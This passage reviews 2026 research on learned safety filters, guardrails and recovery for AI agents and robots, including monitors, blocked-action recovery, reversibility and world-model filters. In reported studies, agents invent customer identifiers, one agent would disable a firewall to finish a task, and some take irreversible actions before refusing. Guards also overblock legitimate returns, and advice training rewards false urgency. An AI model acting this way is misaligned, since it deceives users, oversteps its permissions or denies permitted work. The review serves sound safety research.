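ReGuard ended within budget on 7 of 8 starting carts (87.5%), as did GPT-4o. The untrained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters ended within budget on 5, 4 and 5. ReGuard therefore beat the model it was built from by two carts. Even if the eight carts were a random sample, 7 out of 8 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did well without special training because its training data included a lot of material about online shopping.

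The definition of failure also causes a problem in this task. The safety value is the smallest margin at any time, but the carts start over budget. One of the paper's example carts starts with a single $68.50 item, for a margin of −$18.50. Taking the minimum over all time would count this cart as a failure from the start, even though the agent can remove the item.

Ignoring the starting state would fix that example but not the cart with four items. After the best first removal, the cart still totals $80, so every first action scores −$30 or less. The monitor would reject all of them, even though removing more items could still bring the total within the limit.

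The margin should be measured when the harm occurs. A full cart costs nothing until checkout, so only the total at checkout should count. Before then, the margin can be a fixed positive number, preferably small so that it does not outweigh a later failure when training discounts the future. The four-item cart then has a value of +$10, because the agent can still get the total down to $40. Removing the $10 item first has a value of −$20, and the monitor correctly rejects it. But if an account incurs a fee as soon as it is overdrawn, the margin has to count at every step, because paying the money back an hour later does not cancel the fee.

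Pandya and colleagues sensibly measured success by the total at the final step, but their general equation uses the margin at every step. Counting the margin at every step would favour removing the most expensive items first. In the one run they illustrate, GPT-4o did this, while ReGuard removed the same five items in another order. ReGuard's order hints that it learned to consider only the final total, but imperfect training could also explain it.

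### Advising a driver

In the third task, the model writes a sentence of advice and a simulated person, played by Llama-3.1-8B, steers the car. In one version, the simulated person reads the advice along with the description of the road. In the other, it follows the advice only if the advice sounds urgent, and otherwise picks a different action.

| Driver | Adviser | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
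|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 82.4% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | ReGuard | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Needs urgency | Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 42.9% | 56.7% |
| Needs urgency | ReGuard | 53.3% | 46.5% |

Both advisers' prompts included the correct steering choice, calculated by the ideal filter, and stated when the driver would listen only to urgent advice. The test therefore measures how well training improves the wording of advice, not whether the adviser could work out what to do. With the second driver, the wording improved, but almost half the runs still failed.

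Pandya and colleagues also had ReGuard intervene only when the driver's intended action scored below a small threshold. This too led to more successes and fewer failures than when the driver acted without ReGuard.

Because the margin depends only on what the driver does, training on outcomes rewards any wording that works, whether or not it is true. With the second driver, it rewards calling every piece of advice urgent, but real people might soon stop listening to such advice.

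### What the ReGuard experiments leave open

The environments are tiny, with three numbers describing the car's state, two obstacles that never move, and eight carts in the shopping test. The experiments show that the method can work from text, but they don't show that it would work for an agent with access to someone's email and files. Pandya and colleagues note that ReGuard needs a simulator that reports safety outcomes reliably, which many agent tasks lack.

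The comparison models date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 had to answer with minimal thinking, so their results are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform. A current model that could reason at length or run a short program could probably calculate the turning circle and avoid both obstacles without a filter. GPT-4o's result in the shopping task suggests that the benefit of special training shrinks as the general model improves. That benefit may last longest in tasks whose consequences are hard to infer from a model's training data.

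### Other trained guardrails of 2026

Several other groups trained guardrails for language models in 2026, and they differ on what a guardrail should predict and what it should do next. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removes dangerous tools from an agent's list before the agent chooses one. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents VANGUARD, a guard model that writes a forecast of the agent's run before it gives a verdict. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to find the safety rules that apply to a case. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) rejects individual tokens that are likely to lead to an unsafe response.

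| Guardrail | What it predicts | Where its labels come from | What follows a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReGuard | the smallest future margin under the best recovery | measurements in a simulator | it substitutes its own action |
| SafeMCP | the next state, and the tools that would be dangerous there | simulated tool use | the agent chooses from the remaining tools |
| VANGUARD | how the run will continue | a language model's annotations | it blocks the action |
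| RePolicy | nothing, because it judges a finished run | synthetic runs with safety labels | it only gives a verdict |
| Value-filtered decoding | whether the finished text will be safe | a language-model judge | it draws another token |

SafeMCP's definitions are the closest to those of a safety filter. Its unsafe states include failures and states from which every available action leads to failure. It runs on the server that gives an agent its tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and software. When the agent calls a tool, SafeMCP predicts the resulting state and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. It also predicts which tools would cause irreversible harm from that state and hides them at the next step. In one example, an agent with administrator access would disable a firewall to complete its task. Without the tool to disable the firewall,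 the agent opens only the ports it needs.

For the toy vehicle at d = 3, v = 3, this would mean hiding "hold" and "accelerate". Only "brake" is left, so hiding tools has the same effect here as a recovery policy. When several tools remain, the agent has to work out for itself how to get back to safety.

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent outside the unsafe states always has at least one action with no risk of entering them. That follows only if each action has a single predictable result. On the icy road, the agent may have a chance of recovering even when no action is certain to work, and a filter that hides every risky tool would then leave it with no tools at all.

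SafeMCP trains an 8-billion-parameter model in three stages. The model first learns to predict the results of tool calls and to identify later unsafe steps. It then imitates 2,000 worked examples. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for classifying the next state correctly and for hiding the right tools, with partial credit if its list of tools to hide is nearly correct.

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, leaving out the reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on harmful tasks from 0.19 to 0.36 and did not change its score on harmless ones. Replacing partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards left the harmful score at 0.19 but lowered the harmless one from 0.69 to 0.59, because the filter became too cautious. On another benchmark, ToolEmu, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety rate from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its utility only from 0.25 to 0.22. But the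 training data used tools from both benchmarks, so these results are weaker evidence of how the filter handles unfamiliar tools.

VANGUARD learns to forecast and to judge at the same time. It writes several summaries of what might happen next and gives several verdicts based on each. A summary earns half its reward for matching what happened in the recorded run and half for leading to correct verdicts. On LPS-Bench, which tests long plans by computer-using agents, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 84% without a guard, 32% with the best competing guard and 7.5% with VANGUARD. It was 21% with a version trained without forecasts. Giving VANGUARD the true continuation lowered its rate only to 5.3%, so better forecasts would add little on this benchmark.

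The labels still differ from a safety filter's. GPT-5.5 wrote them after seeing how a simulated agent's run continued, so they partly reflect that agent's choices. A more careful agent might have recovered from the same point. Recovery RL's critic has the same limitation.

Forecasts by models without this training are less useful. *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail for computer-using agents, uses a language model to predict the risks of an action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this design with four recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra. When every action had to pass the check, scores for following safety rules in office-style tasks rose by 3 to 10 points. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one model and fell for three. Predictions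 further ahead, which matter most for a filter, were also less reliable.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the explanations given to the agent with irrelevant text. With one model, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. The agent evidently did not need to understand the forecast to behave more safely. ReGuard avoids this problem by replacing the rejected action with one of its own, so its effect does not depend on how the agent interprets a warning.

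RePolicy instead trains a guard to identify which rules apply. Deleting a file, for example, may be fine in a private folder but forbidden on a shared server. The guard reads a finished run and short descriptions of the available rules, opens the rules that seem relevant, and labels the run safe or unsafe. Reinforcement learning rewards it for opening the right rule and giving the right label.

This training raised RePolicy's rate of finding the right rule from about 94.4% to 98.5%. Its average F1 score for detecting unsafe runs on six benchmarks rose less, from 87.0 to 88.2, and its score on one of them fell from 72 to 63. RePolicy could help a designer choose the failure set for a filter, but it does not predict consequences or offer another action.

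Like ReGuard, value-filtered decoding scores every token by what will follow. Its score V is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the original model writes the rest. The method draws a token from the original model, accepts it if V is at least a threshold c, and otherwise draws again. If every candidate in a batch fails, it takes the one with the highest score. A small classifier learns V from finished responses, so this method needs no reinforcement learning.

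Its main attraction is a limit on needless interventions. If p is the probability that the original model answers a prompt safely, the share of safe responses that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p,

where the average runs over the prompts of those safe responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 2.8% of them, and one of 0.5 at most 11%. The formula assumes that V is exact. For a learned score, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe responses.

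They also compared their method with controlled decoding, which blends scores using the same kind of formula as ReGuard. When they added various amounts of noise to the scores on three sets of prompts, their filter produced more harmless responses than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. A hard threshold might therefore suit ReGuard's advice task too. But the same Llama model rated the responses in both training and testing, and a response rated harmless can still lead to harm later.

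A filter for agents can also be built without a trained network. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) describe an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected folder. From logs, they estimate how each type of action changes these facts, and they allow for errors in the estimates. They calculate the highest probability that any agent limited to the permitted actions would cause irreversible harm, and forbid more actions until that probability is low enough. No unsafe outcome occurred in 1,050 test runs with seven controllers, six of them built on language models.

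ReGuard's scores assume that the agent will choose the best action from now on, while this calculation assumes the worst permitted one. This works because the calculation also assumes that the agent can always safely halt and hand control to a person. Halting suits an agent that is about to delete a database, but not the car on the track, which cannot stop.

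## Do agents recover once an action has been blocked or harm has been done?

In most tests, agents seldom find a permitted alternative after an action is blocked. ReGuard replaces a rejected action with one of its own, but most guardrails only block the action and leave the agent to choose another. The agent's ordinary task policy must then serve as a recovery policy, although it was not trained for recovery.

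### After a blocked action

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. An agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses software tools to change flight bookings or shop orders. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. It must also follow rules, such as checking the customer's identity before changing anything and never inventing an account number.

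The experiment tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each task. In the simplest of three designs, the model acted alone. In the other two, the same model also served as a planner and as a verifier that checked each action, and one of these designs included explicit safety rules in the verifier's prompt. After a rejection, the agent read the reason and tried again. If the verifier rejected a third attempt in the same turn, the action went through anyway. No real safety filter should allow this, but it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier.

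Sah and colleagues report that recovery rates after a block ranged from about 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to nearly 0 on retail tasks. The lowest figures rest on very little data; GPT-OSS-20B had only three safety rejections on retail tasks. Policy rejections were more common. The table compares success after policy rejections with success in all runs, for the design whose verifier had the safety rules.

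| Model and domain | Success in all runs | Success after a policy rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 25.3% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 5.5% | 6.1% |

The agents did almost as well after a rejection as they did overall, so the low recovery rates mostly reflect agents that are weak at the tasks themselves. Across both designs with a verifier, 21.3% of runs without a rejection or a tool error succeeded, compared with 18.7% of runs with only rejections and 7.7% of runs with both. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 workflows and 36 faults, measures an agent's competence at the task separately from its ability to recover, so that weakness at the task isn't mistaken for poor recovery.

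These success rates include runs in which the agent broke a rule. For every combination of model, design and domain, at most about 5% of runs succeeded without a violation. GPT-OSS-20B used invented identifiers in about 94% of its retail runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the lookup, and the run counted as a success.

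Sah and colleagues attribute the lack of safe successes to agents' inability to recover. Their evidence is that the verifier caught 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden retail proposals. But the verifier was prompted to approve every identity search, so it would probably have approved the John Doe lookup. Since the agent rarely used up its three attempts, nearly all the violations in the verified runs must have passed the check. Violations that the verifier missed therefore explain at least part of the result.

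When recovery worked, the agent often had an obvious fallback. One customer wanted a full refund for a flight supposedly booked ten hours earlier. The agent proposed to pay it, but the verifier rejected the refund because the booking was more than a day old and the ticket was not refundable. The agent then explained the policy, held to it when the customer objected, and transferred the case to a person, which was the correct outcome.

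The verified designs needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the agent alone and 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Sah and colleagues call this the "verifier tax", though the planner accounts for part of it. The checks also slowed the agents down. After five turns of an airline conversation, GPT-OSS-20B had succeeded in 16.0% of runs on its own and 9.3% with the safety verifier. After 15 turns, the rates were 22.7% and 22.0%. Without a verifier, GLM-4-9B's success rate on airline tasks rose from 14.7% at turn 10 to 28.7% at turn 30. But in a separate test of GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 added only two percentage points, and raising it to 80 added nothing more. Safe success stayed near zero throughout.

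Better agents also seldom fix the cause of a block and try the action again. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), five models completed 68.9% of their tasks under a guardrail that gave no reasons, but they met the missing requirement and repeated the call for only 5.5% of denied actions. When the guardrail explained each denial, that share rose to 9.1%. Task success also rose, to 70.9%, but this increase could be due to chance. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, tried each denied action 1.9 times on average without explanations and 1.4 times with them.

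A low figure of this kind is not always bad, because some denied actions should never go through. For example, the agent that refused the refund did the right thing, even though its original action was never approved.

Recovery is much more common where an acceptable alternative is easy to find. In a simulated price negotiation in *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), the selling agent recovered from a rejection and reached a valid agreement in 42 of 50 runs. SiLR's agent recovered in all 120 of its power-grid runs, but it could test several proposals per step on a simulator. *When to Intervene?* (He, Zhang and Li, 2026) recorded 725 ordinary errors that agents overcame by themselves, often within a few steps, and suggests intervening only when recovery seems unlikely.

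### Training an agent to fall back

Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to look for a safe fallback. Reinforcement learning for language models often gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Suppose an agent that tries to repair a customer database has a 5% chance of succeeding and will otherwise corrupt it. Attempting the repair gives an average reward of 0.05, while restoring the old version and asking for help gives 0, so training favors the attempt however small its chance of success.

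*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third outcome to success (reward 1) and failure (reward 0): a safe fallback with a reward c between 0 and 1. If the agent succeeds with probability p, attempting the task gives an average reward of p, so falling back is better whenever p is below c.

A designer can work out c from the stakes. Suppose a repaired database is worth 10 points, a corrupted one costs 50, and restoring the old version is worth 0. Trying is then worth

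10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50,

which is positive only if p is above 5/6. On a scale where corruption scores 0 and success scores 1, the fallback scores 50/60, so c is about 0.83. An agent with a 70% chance of success should fall back, and one with a 90% chance should try.

Training works badly if this reward is simply added. Suppose c is 0.4 and the model succeeds in 10% of its attempts early in training. Falling back then earns four times as much on average as making an attempt, so training makes the model fall back more often, which gives it fewer chances to learn how to succeed. Arora and colleagues prove that as one outcome approaches certainty, the standard update shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the others. A model that falls back 99% of the time can therefore get stuck doing so.

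This happened in a maze where the agent could head for a distant goal or an easy-to-reach safe square. With RLOO, a standard method, the agent stopped using the safe square at c = 0.1. At c = 0.2 it still had some success but soon stopped improving, and at c = 0.3 or more it always went to the safe square.

Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) · log(probability of success) + c · log(probability of no error).

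The logarithm gives rare successes much more weight. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a task with c = 0.4, and one succeeds while the other 63 fall back. Under the simple reward, the success scores 1 and each fallback scores 0.4. Before centring and smoothing, GracefulRL gives the success a weight of 0.6/1 + 0.4/64, or about 0.606, and each fallback a weight of 0.4/64, or about 0.006. The success therefore counts 97 times as much as a fallback, instead of 2.5 times. This only works if at least one attempt succeeds. In the maze at c = 0.8, training collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update but not with 64.

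The new objective also encourages more risk than the simple reward does. Suppose the chance of success is fixed at q and the model chooses only how often to try. When q is below c, the best frequency is (1 − c)/(1 − q). At q = 0.3 and c = 0.4, the model should try 86% of the time, whereas under the simple reward it should never try. Raising c to 0.8 lowers the best frequency to 29%, so a designer who wants few errors has to set c high.

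On AIME, a set of hard competition math problems, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly when told to always attempt an answer. At c = 0.8, it answered "I don't know" to nearly three-quarters of the problems. Its wrong answers fell to 8.9% of problems, while its correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

Minesweeper is closer to an agent's work because the model has to act repeatedly and cannot take back a move. Falling back meant ending the game without hitting a mine or clearing the board.

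| Training method | Games lost to a mine | Boards cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Success-only reward | 17.0% | 67.4% |
| GracefulRL with c = 0.25 | 13.4% | 66.0% |
| GracefulRL with c = 0.5 | 6.0% | 77.4% |
| GracefulRL with c = 0.75 | 5.6% | 73.6% |
| RLOO with c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

With the success-only reward, the model made errors much more often late in the game, when a gamble was often the only way left to earn any reward. With GracefulRL at c = 0.5, it made fewer errors and cleared more boards. Arora and colleagues suspect that caution leads the model to positions where finishing is easier.

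GracefulRL puts the fallback inside the task policy, so that policy cannot supervise another agent as a filter can. The experiments also always offered a safe fallback, since a model can output "I don't know" at any time. The toy vehicle at d = 0, v = 3, by contrast, has no safe action left. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, where the fallback might take many steps.

Timing matters too. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that take an irreversible action first and only then announce that they refuse the task.

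### Repairing harm

If the harm has already happened, the agent needs a plan to repair it. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which plans people prefer. A language model wrote scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible repairs. The researchers used comments from 20 people with programming skills to draw up eight criteria, including speed, thoroughness and respect for the user's choices. A larger group then rated pairs of plans on these criteria and chose the better plan in each pair, which produced 1,130 comparisons.

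People preferred fast, narrowly targeted plans. With the other ratings held equal, one extra point for speed on a five-point scale raised the odds of choosing a plan by about 29%, and one extra point for thoroughness lowered them by about 27%. Preferences also depended on the setting. For example, communication and user choice mattered more in scenarios about mental health support. But two people rating the same pair of plans agreed only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's κ was 0.15), and a preference for quick repairs doesn't show that they work.

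Li and colleagues trained a small reward model on these choices and tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 repair tasks on a Linux desktop, with limits of 15 or 50 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans for each task, the reward model chose one, and the agent carried it out. In a second version, GPT-4.1 chose the plan using the eight criteria. People then compared videos of two repairs at a time and picked the better repair.

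| Comparison | Preferred by people | Preferred by a GPT-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model over no plan selection | 67% | 67% |
| Written criteria over no plan selection | 61% | 75% |
| Reward model over written criteria | 57% | 40% |

Both methods beat the unaided agent, but the two kinds of judge disagreed about which method was better. The unaided agent received no written plan, so some of the gain may come from planning rather than from human preferences. In the test, the agent was told about the harm and did not have to detect it. The judges only compared repairs with each other, so the percentages do not measure how often the computer ended up safe.

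In one BackBench task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public channel. It deletes the message, checks who has access and posts the file in the right channel. This is a sensible repair, but it doesn't undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read the data.

### What can be undone

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) write that a repair can restore the earlier situation only if somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They sort agents' actions into five classes on this basis.

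| Class | Meaning | Share of 536 tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | changes nothing | 62.1% |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 5.8% |
| R2 | the agent can make up for the change at a known, limited cost | 3.4% |
| R3 | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% |
| R4 | nobody can undo it | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are labeled irreversible. These labels are only drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the old ones for 75 tools and were more pessimistic for 67.

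A tool's name is often not enough to tell whether its effects can be reversed. In tests, whether closing a browser tab lost unsaved text depended on the browser and the type of text box. Even a read-only tool can have irreversible effects, because an agent that has seen private data can leak it through the URL of a web page it requests.

Undoing an action can also cause new harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, then someone else changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but erased the other person's work. A method that merged the changes kept that work, but a person had to decide what to do when both edits affected the same line. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and environment to an earlier checkpoint and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. Like any rollback, it can restore only what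 the checkpoint covers.

These limits suggest checking whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. Reset policies in robotics do this with a learned estimate. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a handwritten list of which tools undo which others. Before each call that would change something, POLAR searches the list for a sequence of actions that would reverse it. It scores each step between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. An exact inverse scores close to 1, while a step that only compensates for the change loses points for what it cannot restore. If the list's author has 90% confidence in such a step and assigns it a loss of 10%, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

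On a newer version of τ-bench, POLAR raised the average score in only 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three domains. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points but lowered those of the two stronger ones. On retail tasks, it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, even though the customer may want them.

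Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo actions. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR restricted to exact inverses blocks almost every change. With one of the weaker models, this version gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may score better when it changes less. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their results show no benefit beyond refusing everything, and that task scores do not measure prevented harm.

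Reversibility determines how late a filter can act. If an agent wrongly edits a private file and a saved copy exists, the filter can restore the file afterwards. But if the agent emails a password to a stranger, the password is exposed once the stranger reads it, so the filter has to stop the email before it is sent. Reversibility is still a poor test of whether an action is safe, because an irreversible action, such as paying a correct invoice, may be harmless.

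Deleting a backup is a less obvious case, because no data is lost while the original still exists. But if the disk might fail, no policy can now guarantee that the data will survive, so the agent has already left the safe set. A monitor has to protect the backup itself, because once the original is lost too, there is nothing left to restore from.

A better model cannot remove this limit. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, no planner or prompt can remove the need to compensate for it. Only different tools or a different order of work can help. For example, an email program could hold every message for a minute before sending it, so that the recovery policy could still cancel it.

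## How far can a learned filter be trusted, and what does it cost the task?

With a perfect safety filter, an agent can perform the task as well as the best policy that never fails. A learned filter lets some dangerous actions through and blocks some harmless ones. If it also relies on a learned model of the world, it inherits that model's mistakes.

### The cost of a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a least restrictive filter does not limit what an agent can learn to achieve, contrary to what engineers have often assumed. An agent that trains and runs with such a filter never fails, and in the long run it can earn as much reward as the best policy that always avoids failure.

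The proof treats the filter as part of the world. The agent may propose anything, and the world responds to whatever the filter lets through. This is still an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here. Let W(s) be the best return from state s. For the best safe policy,

W(s) = max over safe actions a of (r(s, a) + γ · average of W(s′)).

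For the filtered agent,

W(s) = max over all actions a of (r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · average of W(s′)),

where φ(s, a) is the action that the filter outputs when the agent proposes a. A least restrictive filter outputs only safe actions, and it can output every one of them because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. Both equations therefore choose among the same actions, and they have the same solution.

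The best safe policy may earn a lower return than an unsafe one. At d = 6, v = 3, the toy vehicle earns the most by accelerating and then crashing, for a return of 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8. The best safe policy holds its speed once and then brakes, for a return of 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61. A perfect filter allows this policy, but a filter that requires one spare metre makes the vehicle brake at once, and the best return falls to 4.61. In this example, safety reduces the return by 0.19, and the filter's extra caution reduces it by another 1.00.

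The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the environment's dynamics change over time. It also requires a perfect filter that stays in place after training. Like Recovery RL's relabelled estimates, the theorem gives no guarantee about the task policy without the filter. *FAITH* (2026), a later method that trains a filter and a task policy together, includes a similar theorem but states that this result is no guarantee for a learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one.

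### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in the simulated-car experiment described earlier, where the filter that simulated each rescue allowed no violations and the one that used only the learned value allowed some. The two tasks came from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In one, a small robot car drives to a goal past four pillars. In the other, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall.

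With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as with CPO or an unfiltered learner. The simulating filter also sped up learning on the circle task, probably because the car spent less time on runs that ended at the wall.

CPO earned much less reward within the same number of steps. With longer training, it caught up on the goal task but still trailed the simulating filter on the circle task. It also used a smaller network, with 64 units per layer instead of 256, so the comparison is weak evidence about constrained methods in general.

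The simulating filter approved an action only if the recovery policy could then bring the car almost to rest within 100 steps without hitting anything. The zero violations therefore depended on the car being safe once it had nearly stopped.

The count covers only the training of the task policy. The filter had already trained for 2 million simulated steps, while the task comparisons used 100,000 and 150,000 steps. A robot that had to learn its filter in the real world would have many of its accidents while training the filter.

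### Filters trained inside a learned world model

No good simulator exists for sweets spilling out of a bag, so *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a filter inside a *world model*, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the results of a robot's actions. An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a *latent*. A second network predicts the next latent from the current one and an action, and a classifier trained on labelled images recognises latents that show a failure. Training applies the discounted safety equation to the predicted latents, so the filter can learn without causing further accidents.

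The researchers recorded 1,300 runs of a robot arm handling an open bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They then tested the filter on a task policy that had learned from sealed bags and so lifted the bag by the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, losing a single sweet in 3 of those 4. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

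The same filter worked on Skittles bags in new colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new appearance, but the predictions were still based on how the old bag moved.

An error of this kind does the most harm when it overestimates safety, because the safety equation uses the best available next state. At d = 2, v = 3, the toy vehicle will crash whatever it does. Suppose the recordings contain no acceleration this close to a wall, and the world model wrongly predicts that accelerating puts the vehicle at rest 10 metres away. The undiscounted equation then gives the state a value of min{2, 10} = 2, so the monitor classifies the state as safe and the recovery policy accelerates the vehicle into the wall.

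In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a world model trained with no recordings of a simulated car entering one of two obstacles. When they simulated a drive into that obstacle, the model predicted that the car would suddenly reappear in a safe place.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar situations to the failure set. Several networks learn to predict the next latent from the same recordings. Where they have seen enough data, they should agree, so their disagreement u measures how unfamiliar an action is in a given state. The margin becomes

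min{ ordinary margin, κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the largest permitted disagreement and κ sets the scale. The safety equation carries this margin backwards like any other, so the filter learns to turn away before it reaches unfamiliar territory, and its recovery policy also prefers familiar actions.

UNISafe was tested on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

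| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder measure also includes random noise, which more data would not remove. Using it prevented slightly more failures but left over a quarter of the runs unfinished. In a test with a simulated car, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states, but raising the threshold ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

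Disagreement between networks can miss errors, because networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed, and the car crashed.

### Learning from prediction errors

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with what the robot observes one step later. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent, then searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, the recovery policy takes over. The filter therefore mostly leaves the task policy alone when recent predictions have been accurate, and intervenes more readily as the errors grow.

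The radius adapts through a number α_t. A lower α_t means a larger radius:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss),

where a miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers α_t by 0.04, and every other step raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is a miss.

Recorded movements were replayed in 480 runs on a real arm that tips a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented most of the damage that simpler filters missed. When the world model received camera images ten steps late, the new filter rescued about twice as many failing runs as the next best method. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. The new filter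 takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others, but was still fast enough for this robot.

The correction covers only the next prediction. Suppose the toy vehicle is on ice at d = 7, v = 3, and slides one extra metre on every moving step. Its filter has learned to allow for an error of one metre. If the vehicle holds its speed, the model predicts d = 4, and the filter also checks d = 3, where a vehicle on a dry road could just stop in time. The filter approves the action because its value function doesn't account for later slides. On ice, the vehicle needs 5 metres to stop but has only 3, so it crashes. Braking at d = 7 would have prevented the crash.

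Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that this happens on no more than a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. For 100 steps, that limit is 62%. Because the limit is loose and covers prediction errors rather than spilled tomatoes, the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

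### When safe and unsafe states look the same

A filter cannot use information that its encoder has discarded. Suppose the toy vehicle's monitor receives the distance but not the speed. At 5 metres, the vehicle can stop from speed 3 but not from speed 4. The monitor must treat both states alike, so it either accepts a state that leads to a crash or rejects a safe one.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures a filter's conservatism by grouping recorded steps with similar latents and similar actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe steps that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe step. To reject every unsafe step, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also reject all the safe steps in those cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe steps it can refuse.

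They tested the filter on a ball that rolls through a U-shaped maze to a goal. A block stands in a random place and is visible only in the camera images. When the filter rejects an action, it brakes the ball. They compared three places to use the safety labels: in a classifier added to a finished world model, in the training of the world model itself, and in a separate encoder trained only on safety. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

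| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
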